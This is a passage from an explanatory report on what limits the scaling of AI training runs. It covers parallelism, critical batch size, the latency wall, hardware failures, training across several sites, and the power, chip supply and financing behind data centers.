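Developers can also divide the work within a layer. A layer is essentially a large table of parameters by which the chips multiply their data. If each chip holds one block of the table, it produces only part of each sum, so the chips have to combine their results in every layer. On the same servers, combining the results takes longer than the arithmetic if a server's block is smaller than about 26,400 by 26,400 parameters. Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, had tables of 12,288 by 49,152, slightly smaller than one such block. Its developers divided each layer among the eight chips of one server, where the links are much faster than those between servers.

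A third option is to give each group of chips different layers. Each group sends its results to the group that holds the next layers. This requires sending little data, but the last group has nothing to do until the first results reach it. Developers shorten the wait by splitting the batch into pieces and sending them through one after another. With p groups and m pieces, the groups are idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. For eight groups, that is 47% with eight pieces and 10% with 64. A schedule published in 2024 fills the gaps with calculations that no other group needs yet, which removes the idle time entirely if there are at least 2p − 1 pieces. But chips have to read the parameters from memory again for every piece, and this takes longer than the arithmetic if the pieces are very small.

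Finally, many recent models contain several alternative versions of a layer, called experts, and send each token to only one or a few of them. Different chips can hold different experts and exchange the tokens' intermediate results. The same transfer can carry a token to the next layer, so the extra traffic is small if each token goes to one expert. However, each expert processes only part of the batch, which leaves less arithmetic for every parameter that the chips read or exchange. If many tokens go to the same expert, the other chips have to wait for the chip that holds it.

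Combining the methods reduces network traffic. In a simplified case that counts only this traffic, the best way to use 16 times as many chips is to double the number of copies of the model, divide the layers among twice as many groups of chips, and split each layer into four times as many parts.

### The critical batch size

Dividing a batch among more copies would be easy if developers could enlarge the batch indefinitely. But a larger batch helps only by making the gradient more accurate. While the batch is small, doubling it halves the number of steps the model needs. Once the gradient is accurate, more tokens add work but hardly any progress. As Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain, McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018. With a batch of b tokens, one step improves the model by

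improvement = maximum / (1 + B/b)

The maximum is what an infinitely large batch would achieve. A batch of B tokens, the critical batch size, achieves half of it. A batch ten times as large achieves 91%, so ten times the arithmetic brings only 1.8 times the progress. If the formula holds throughout a run, training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data.

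McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size rises as a model's errors become rarer. Later researchers have linked it to the amount of training data. *Power Lines* (2025) reports such a link and cites earlier experiments with a 302-million-parameter model, where the critical batch size was 22.91 × D^0.47 for a run of D tokens. By that formula, a hundred times as much data allows batches about nine times as large. Model size made little difference.

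Other experiments roughly agree. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the formula gives a critical size of 1.2 million tokens. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), runs of that length gave almost the same result with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, so the formula's estimate may be somewhat too low for that paper's training method. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical size changes during a run and found the same trend in models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. When they trained the smaller model with batches that started small and grew, it did slightly better than the original with 43% fewer steps.

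Nobody has published such measurements for runs as large as the ones companies plan. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extrapolates the results in *Power Lines* to a run of 2,000 trillion tokens and gets a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. The formula from the 302-million-parameter model gives about 360 million. For comparison, the largest batch in DeepSeek-V3's training had 63 million tokens.

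### Where efficiency falls, and the latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a three-month run on chips that never fail. They give the model 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research found makes the best use of computing, and count only the multiplications in its layers, which make up most of the computation. In their main case, the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Their program searches for the way to divide the work among the chips that finishes soonest. They treat efficiency as having started to fall when the chips run at less than 80% of the speed that a single chip can sustain.

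With H100 servers, the network and the chips' memory can't deliver data fast enough in runs larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a dense model (one without experts), or 7 × 10²⁸ for one with experts. A dense run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy about 6 million H100s for three months at 40% of peak speed. In larger runs, adding chips still shortens the training time because it adds network connections, but ten times as many chips might make the run only about five times as fast.

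Far beyond that point, adding more chips does not help at all. This limit depends on latency, the delay before even the smallest exchange or multiplication finishes. The chips have to go through a model's layers in order, forward and then backward, with two multiplications per layer each way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication, so a model with 100 layers needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step. A three-month run can therefore complete at most 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, it can process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model of 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training that model takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Amdahl's argument applies here too, with the sequence of layers and steps as the serial part.

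The position of this latency wall depends on the square of most of these numbers. Halving the delay or doubling the batch raises it fourfold, and so does training for six months. Doubling the number of layers lowers it by the same factor, so wide models with few layers would allow larger runs. Better hardware can also postpone the loss of efficiency, as these estimates by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show:

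| Hardware | Efficiency starts to fall, dense model (FLOP) | Same, model with experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All chips linked as fast as those in one server | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Both, with unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

For dense models, faster links alone give a 20-fold gain and shorter delays alone give a fivefold gain, but the two together give a 2,500-fold gain. A tenfold cut in delays is probably about the most that anything like current technology allows, because the delay for a whole exchange would then be only a few times that of a single access to a chip's own memory.

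The largest hardware change since that paper is that fast links now join more chips into one group. Nvidia's GB200 racks join 72 chips, while an H100 server joins eight. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack does 8-bit arithmetic about 25 times as fast as an H100 server but has only nine times the bandwidth to the outside network. With these figures, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth formula puts the point where efficiency falls about ten times as high as before, provided that memory has kept pace with arithmetic. The larger group therefore more than makes up for the relatively slower outside network.

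Real networks also have longer delays between distant chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster in which the delay between chips in different buildings is 30 times as long as within a rack. Meta keeps each copy of the model inside one building, so only gradients travel between buildings. In a test on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, a dense model with several trillion parameters trained at about 450 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 45% of the 16-bit peak. That is slightly above the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assume for training runs in general. At this size, data movement does not yet seem to slow training much. This fits the calculation, since 98,000 chips are about a sixtieth of 6 million.

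The newer measurements of critical batch size could matter more than the hardware. For a dense run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the formula from the 302-million-parameter model gives a batch of about 140 million tokens, five times what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume. If the formula held at all scales, the latency wall would move from 2 × 10³¹ to about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's researchers reported an even steeper relationship. Using it, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find no loss of efficiency until 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though they consider this rather optimistic. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so the location of the wall is not known to within a few powers of ten.

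Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Efficiency on H100 servers would start to fall at 40 times that amount, and the latency wall is at 40,000 times. If the largest runs had kept growing 4–5-fold a year since Grok 4, they would reach the first point around the end of 2027 and the second in 2032 or 2033. Epoch AI's projection implies a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, which lies between the two. That run would be inefficient on H100s but, by the table's figures, close to full efficiency with faster links. Epoch AI also notes that the part of training compute used for reinforcement learning and generating data is easier to divide among chips.

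### How often a large machine fails

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave out failures, although in ordinary training one broken chip stops all the others. If chips fail independently, a machine with N chips fails N times as often as one chip. Supercomputer designers have long worried about a "reliability wall", a size at which a machine would spend all its time saving its work and recovering from failures.

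The best-known data on failures come from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* reports 419 failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one every three hours. That is about one failure per 50,000 hours of chip time. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 30 minutes, and a cluster of a million would have one every three minutes.

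Developers protect a run by regularly saving a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, and returning to the last one after a failure. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work. Let c be the time it takes to save, t the interval between checkpoints and M the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share c/t of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so repeating it takes up a share t/(2M). The total is smallest when

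t = √(2 × c × M)

and the share of time lost is then √(2c/M). Epoch AI estimates that saving took 2.5 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B. With the same saving time, larger machines would lose more:

| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval between checkpoints | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 3.9 minutes | 2.1% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 95 seconds | 5.3% |
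| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 30 seconds | 17% |

Ten times as many chips therefore increase this loss by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2. But the formula leaves out the time needed to restart, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at five minutes for Llama 3.1 405B. Restarts of that length would take up about another 3% of training time with 16,384 chips and about another sixth with 100,000. With a million chips, the next failure would usually come before the restart had finished.

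Newer figures for failure rates conflict. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 chips. With eight chips per server, this is one interruption per 83,000 hours of chip time, a noticeably lower rate than for Llama 3.1 405B. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, most often through faults in the chips' memory. At this rate, a job on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every 50 minutes. But the same paper also gives a figure of one failure every 18 minutes at that size. It describes this figure once as an estimate and once as production data, and does not explain the difference. The 18-minute figure matches an earlier projection by Meta researchers, quoted in Futuriom's *Clockwork.io Guarantees AI Training Uptime* (2026), of 1.8 hours between failures for 16,384 chips and 0.23 hours for 131,072. Both work out to about one failure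 per 30,000 hours of chip time.

A faulty chip may keep running but return wrong numbers without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini training. On the newer Meta job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted data and other numerical errors to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values. Restarting from a checkpoint doesn't help if the checkpoint was saved after the error entered the model.

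### Whether failures limit training

Completed runs lost little time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent 97% of its time on useful training. For Meta's job on 32,000 chips, the figure was 95–97%.

At 100,000 chips, restarting becomes the main problem. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000, where a full restart took up to ten minutes. If the machine fails every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. If it fails every 50 minutes, the same restart leaves 80%, so how well ordinary methods would work depends heavily on which failure rate is right.

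Salpekar and colleagues divide the machine into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the other 11 continue with slightly smaller batches. When the missing group returns, it fetches the current parameters from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which all the copies match again. The researchers calculate that this raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

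The 80% figure is based on the assumption that each failure stops the whole machine for three minutes in total. In their test on 98,000 chips, the researchers deliberately made one group fail, once. The machine stopped for about three minutes when the group failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned. If every failure caused stops that long, useful time would be about 71%. The researchers have since fixed two causes of delay that accounted for 90 seconds, but they have not repeated the test. They also found that missing groups made no lasting difference to the model, but they checked this only on 256 chips and with much smaller models.

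In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated training on up to 600,000 chips. Their method has several groups of chips process the same data, so the gradient is still complete if one group fails. Training took 40–50% less time than with traditional replication, in which whole groups duplicate each other. But the chips still did two to three times as much arithmetic as a run without failures would need.

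Epoch AI concludes that failures will not limit training runs at any foreseeable size. If the model stays the same and saving it still takes 2.5 seconds, a run could grow to about 70 million chips before the average time between failures was as short as the time needed to save. If each chip instead copies its data into the memory of four others rather than sending it to storage, saving takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to about 560 million chips. Data would then be lost only if several particular chips failed at nearly the same moment.

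For larger models, Epoch AI gives limits of 94 billion chips if network bandwidth grows with the square root of the number of chips, and 9 × 10²¹ if bandwidth grows in proportion to that number. Both figures are wrong because the formula for model size leaves out how long the chips train. It gives a model of only 2 billion parameters for a million chips, although Meta trained one with 405 billion on 16,384 chips. For a run of 100 days, the corrected limits are about 30 million and 10¹⁵ chips. Even the lower limit is 15 times the 2 million chips that Pilz and colleagues project for the leading machine of 2030.

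These limits all compare the time between failures with the time needed to save, and leave out the time needed to restart. To deal with slow restarts, Epoch AI proposes keeping spare servers ready. It expects 20 servers to fail an hour in a machine with a million chips, so if replacing one takes a day, 480 spares are enough, or less than half a percent of the machine. Spares remove the wait for new hardware, but Meta's restarts took ten minutes even with spares. A run on a million chips therefore depends on methods that let most of the machine continue after a failure, and nobody has yet published results for such a method over a full run of that size. The machine needs such methods only because its chips are training one model together. In a machine that runs many independent jobs, a failed chip stops only its own job, so failures do not set a general limit on a machine's size.

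### Training at several sites

Dividing the data also lets developers train one model in several places, which they may need to do to get enough electricity. Copies of the model exchange gradients only once per step, so they can be farther apart than chips that share a layer.

Google has trained models across several sites since its first Gemini model. According to *multicluster training*, it formed groups of 4,096 of its own chips, gave each group one copy of the model and combined the groups' gradients across sites. The number of sites and the distance between them are unclear, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Google later trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. In 2025, Nvidia trained a model of 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart, the longest distance in a reported test of a large model. Nvidia has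 also added support for such training to the software it offers developers.

There is less public evidence on how much efficiency developers lose by splitting training across sites. Meta's test in four buildings reached 45% of peak speed, but the buildings were close together and shared one network. Transformer considers the loss hard to determine but infers that it must be substantial, because companies keep trying to build giant data centers even though power is hard to find. That inference is weak, because a single site also needs fewer permits, fewer construction crews and simpler software.

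Epoch AI has calculated what a much larger run would require. Its example has 23 sites in the eastern United States with a total of 10 gigawatts, connected in a ring by 4,800 km of optical fiber. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run would have 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Signals would take 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Sending the gradients would take much longer, about 190 milliseconds, even at 6 petabits a second, which is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Exchanging gradients would therefore lengthen each step by at most 5%, and by less if the chips can calculate at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

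The 5% slowdown depends on the critical batch size. If that is 360 million tokens instead of 1.1 billion, the run needs three times as many steps, each a third as long. The exchange still takes the same time, so it lengthens each step by up to 14%. With DeepSeek-V3's batch size of 63 million tokens, it could lengthen each step by 80%. Extra bandwidth would reduce the slowdown at fairly low cost, but only until the 24 milliseconds of travel time account for most of the delay.

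Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for computers to exchange full gradients at every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis, which develop training methods for scattered computers, have trained models with billions of parameters over the internet by sending much less data, but these models are still far smaller than the leading ones.

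Companies with their own fiber have an advantage. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, and that Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have worked out how to train across several of them. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power there, and to spread a training run over distant sites mainly when it needs more than about 10 gigawatts.

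## Electricity, chip supply and money

A company that spreads a training run over several sites still needs enough electricity, chips and money for all of them. Shortages of these limit how fast computing power can grow, but they don't set a maximum size for a machine. If chip factories never expanded again, they would still make the same number of chips every year, and the world's stock would grow until old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived. But a forecast that extends an exponential trend can be right only if the yearly supply keeps multiplying too.

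### Epoch AI's estimate of 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to estimate these limits. It examines whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, treating power, chips, data and latency separately. For each, it estimates how much would exist in 2030, how much one developer could use, and how large a training run that would allow. It assumes that a run would last two to nine months and that one developer could get 10–40% of the available power or chips.

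| Constraint | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delay of 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

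Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4 and almost exactly what fourfold yearly growth would produce. Epoch expected electricity to become the limit first, followed by chips.

To estimate how much power a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need, the researchers started from Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation. But the researchers expected that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or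 6 gigawatts.

One estimate of the electricity available for AI in 2030 subtracts the needs of ordinary computing from the total capacity of US data centers. That capacity was about 40 gigawatts and would reach 90 by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Ordinary computing would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run could draw 8 gigawatts. The subtraction is the weak point, because a small change in the total causes a large change in the remainder. If capacity grew 10% a year, only about 11 gigawatts would be left for AI, and at 20% there would be nearly 60.

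The estimate for data is even less certain. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the researchers put the text on the indexed web at 500 trillion. A model trained on all of it could use about 30 times as much data and have 30 times as many parameters, so training it would take about 900 times as much computing, up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. To go further, developers would need images, video, or text written by AI models. The researchers guessed that an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens, but thought anything from 2 to 290 was possible. Generating enough text with AI models would take about as much computing as training on it, so it would roughly double the total computing needed.

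The latency estimate builds on delays that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured, and its range includes their figure of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for the latency wall.

### How the power estimate looks in 2026

The 2024 study's estimate of AI's power supply now looks too low. The study put North American AI data centers at 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and implied growth of 47% a year, which would bring them to 9.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May 2026 give OpenAI and Anthropic alone 10–12 gigawatts by then. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, while the study expected the largest company to have about 10 in 2030.

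But the study also assumed that a company would devote 80% of its capacity to one training run. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the industry's power was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If OpenAI had 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and used a third for training, its largest run could draw at most 4 gigawatts. That is half the study's figure, but it would be available more than two years earlier. The two errors partly cancel out, so the conclusion about 2030 still looks reasonable.

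### The forecast of 4–16 gigawatts for one run

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, published a forecast of how much power the largest training run would need. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) derives the growth in power from three other growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in running time)

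In the past, compute grew about fourfold a year, efficiency (computing per watt) 1.4-fold and running time 1.26-fold. Dividing the first figure by the other two implies that power grew 2.27-fold a year, close to the measured growth of about 2.2-fold.

For the years to 2030, the researchers assumed that compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year (range 3.6 to 4.9) and that efficiency would improve 33–52% a year. The lower efficiency figure is an average of two measured trends, and the higher one adds a doubling over five years from the switch to 8-bit training. They expected running times to grow only 10–20% a year, because many runs already lasted 100 days and developers want to release new models quickly. When they drew random values from these ranges, power demand grew 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The largest run, which needed about 100 megawatts in early 2025, would then need 1–2 gigawatts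 by 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts by 2030.

This is faster than past growth mostly because the researchers assumed that developers would make up for shorter runs by building larger machines. EPRI acknowledges that developers might instead accept slower growth in compute. If power kept growing 2.2-fold a year, with middle values for efficiency and running time, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. After five years, the largest run would use less than half the compute that the trend implies.

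OpenAI's figures fit the lower end of the efficiency range. Its data center capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, while its computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, grew a little over fourfold. Computing per watt therefore improved by about a third. But Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from the electrical capacity, so this is not an independent test.

The forecast projects demand without modeling whether anyone can supply the power. A run at the top of the range would use 16 gigawatts, more than 1% of US generating capacity. At the same growth rates, a run in late 2026 would use roughly 350–550 megawatts, less than half of what New Carlisle could already supply.

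### Getting the electricity

Electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it, so a developer that can afford the chips can usually afford the power. In 2024, Epoch AI put the price of a gas power plant at about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 if it captures its carbon emissions, and H100s at about $17,000 per kilowatt of power they need. At those prices, gas plants for a 6-gigawatt machine would cost $5–15 billion, and the chips just over $100 billion. Building and running the plants would add around 20% to the cost of the chips. This would rise to perhaps 40% by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were becoming more energy-efficient.

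Time is the greater obstacle. As of 2024, builders could finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a US plant waited about five years for permission to connect to the grid. Transformers could take two years to arrive, and a new transmission line took about ten. Epoch AI has since found that the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in less than two years. It assumes by default that fitting out a building takes 150 days after the roof is finished. A data center can therefore be ready years before a new transmission line it depends on.

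Companies have looked for ways to avoid waiting for grid power. xAI ran gas generators at Colossus to supplement its grid supply while it waited for more. Amazon arranged to buy up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania, but two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs, and tried to limit the deal to 300 megawatts. Few existing plants could support much larger deals. Only about 27 US power plants have a capacity above 2.5 gigawatts, the largest has 6.8 gigawatts, and long-term contracts already cover much of their output.

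The nearly 300 data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest US cluster, had 5 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and utilities' plans implied about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI therefore thought that a training run using one local grid was unlikely to exceed 10 gigawatts. The United States as a whole has expanded its power supply faster, adding an average of 25 gigawatts of gas plants a year between 2000 and 2010. Epoch AI thought that suppliers could add 100 gigawatts for AI if they planned three to five years ahead, but that going far beyond this would take an unprecedented effort.

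### Chips, packaging and memory

Packaging and memory were the main limits on the supply of AI chips in 2024. To make an H100, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints processors on silicon wafers, then joins each one to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data much faster than ordinary memory, in a step called packaging. Epoch AI calculated that the 2 million H100s expected that year would need only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of wafers. TSMC could therefore make many more processors, but could not package them all.

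TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 33,000–35,000 by the end of 2024, then by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had almost sold out until 2026. They were expanding partly by converting production lines for ordinary memory, which left less for other buyers. This fits ITPro's report, in its coverage of the 2026 TOP500 lists, that cloud companies' memory purchases delayed other supercomputers.

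From such plans, Epoch AI estimated that production of AI chips would grow 30–100% a year and that new chips would be 44% faster each year. The computing power of a year's production would then grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The estimate has held up well so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 800,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. The whole world had 1.5–3.5 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024.

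Supply has still not kept up with demand. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. Microsoft had the money for its planned spending in the third quarter but spent less because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft made a small cut to its spending plan for the year for this reason, from $175 billion to $170 billion.

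Wafers could become the limit if AI takes a much larger share of them. TSMC's wafer capacity grew only 8% a year between 2014 and 2023. Epoch AI's upper estimate for 2030 assumes that TSMC uses all its advanced wafers for AI chips from 2024 on, which would allow training runs of 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Once AI chips took all those wafers, their production could grow only as fast as new factories opened. Other customers would lose their supply, though AI chips are so profitable that Nvidia could probably outbid many of them.

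### Spending and cash flow

Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for their data centers from what their businesses earned. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Spending had grown about 70% a year since early 2023 and cash flow about 23%. If these trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The estimate stayed between the second and fourth quarters when Epoch AI fitted the cash flow trend from different start dates.

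The forecast was accurate. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) cites a Reuters analysis in which the five companies spent $556.9 billion from January to September and had a cash flow of $542.9 billion. This was the first time since 2011 that their spending exceeded their cash flow. Cash flow grew by 29%, faster than Epoch AI's trend, but spending doubled.

The forecasts for individual companies were less accurate. The table compares them with the third-quarter free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) reported by 王 (2026) in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

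| Company | Forecast date when spending overtakes cash flow | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Meta went into deficit a year early, but the deficit was small and a single quarter can be unusual. Alphabet's deficit came partly from a European fine of $5.2 billion and the cost of building up a stock of TPUs to sell.

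A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for a data center at once but counts the cost against profit over several years. All five companies were still profitable in June, but they need savings, lenders or investors to fund further growth. They have already freed up some cash by cutting share buybacks 83%, to $13.6 billion over nine months. They still paid shareholders $50.6 billion in total, so with the $14 billion deficit they had to find about $65 billion elsewhere. That is only 12% of their capital spending, but the share will rise quickly if spending keeps growing faster than cash flow.

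Companies are now raising much larger sums. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, says Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta plans to issue $95 billion with support from chip makers. The article also puts SpaceX's planned investment for 2027 at $278 billion, up from $88 billion in 2026. Investors were less enthusiastic in October, when Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after its results, although its cloud revenue had doubled.

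### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

AI developers such as Anthropic have much less cash than the cloud companies, so they are a harder test of whether lenders will fund growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in US computing. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of which lenders arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

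A company created for the purpose borrows about $34.5 billion, buys TPUs that need more than a gigawatt of power, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Broadcom takes this risk because it profits from selling the chips. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion pays 8.5% because its lenders have no such protection and are repaid last.

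Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Several developers own the sites, and the cloud company Fluidstack will rent them for Anthropic's use. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Using several developers saved time because each already controlled a site with permits and a large power connection.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on growth in the near term. Anthropic's case shows that a company can finance machines worth several times its yearly revenue, but lenders accepted Anthropic's risk without Broadcom's support on only 13% of the chip debt. The rest depends on suppliers whose income comes partly from AI. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic's revenue, the resale value of its chips and the suppliers' profits would probably fall together.

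Broadcom and the lenders next want to use the same method on a much larger scale, for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. At up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, that could require nearly $700 billion of debt, not counting the cost of any buildings. Epoch AI published its analysis in August, so it could not account for the fall in technology shares in October.

### The revenue that growth requires

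Lenders will keep lending only if revenue also grows. So far it has grown fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. The two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, which makes Anthropic's figure look larger. Growth may have slowed during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four more months to double again.

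If the large cloud companies spent $1.1 trillion a year on equipment and buildings until they were replacing old equipment as fast as they bought new, then as a rough estimate they would need to earn at least $1.1 trillion a year from it, plus enough to cover electricity, staff and interest. The whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. It would have to grow about 5.5-fold to reach $1.1 trillion, which would take 19 months if it tripled every year but more than four years if it grew 50% a year. The true gap is smaller, because some of the equipment runs ordinary cloud services or makes Meta's advertising more effective.

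You and Bye interpret the growth of 2026 in two ways. It may be a single jump, like the one ChatGPT caused in 2023, that came from AI systems becoming good enough at programming. Growth would then slow as most potential customers adopted them. Or each improvement in AI may open new markets, so growth continues as long as the systems improve. Even if progress stopped, revenue would rise for a while as more people adopted existing systems. But revenue can't triple every year for long, because after about six years it would be as large as the present world economy.

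### Whether growth slows after 2027

Most forecasters expect spending to rise steeply in 2027. Fortune (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan expected the cloud companies to spend over $1.1 trillion and generate over $900 billion in operating cash flow. Even under this favorable forecast, their spending would exceed their operating cash flow by about $200 billion. 王 quotes a higher industry estimate of spending, $1.3 trillion.

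Forecasts differ more about what follows. The average analyst forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. The credit rating agency S&P expects six large companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 王. EPRI's white paper argues that growth in the cost and power of the largest training runs almost certainly has to slow by the 2030s, because both were roughly doubling every year, which would multiply them a thousandfold in a decade.

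Those who expect the trend to continue point out that spending forecasts have been too low. Analysts' average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web (2026). The forecasts may therefore level off after 2027 only because analysts are reluctant to predict further growth so far ahead. Epoch AI's 2025 projection also has growth continuing until 2030. According to its more cautious analysis of May 2026, however, the leading developers could within a few years run out of other companies' capacity to take over.

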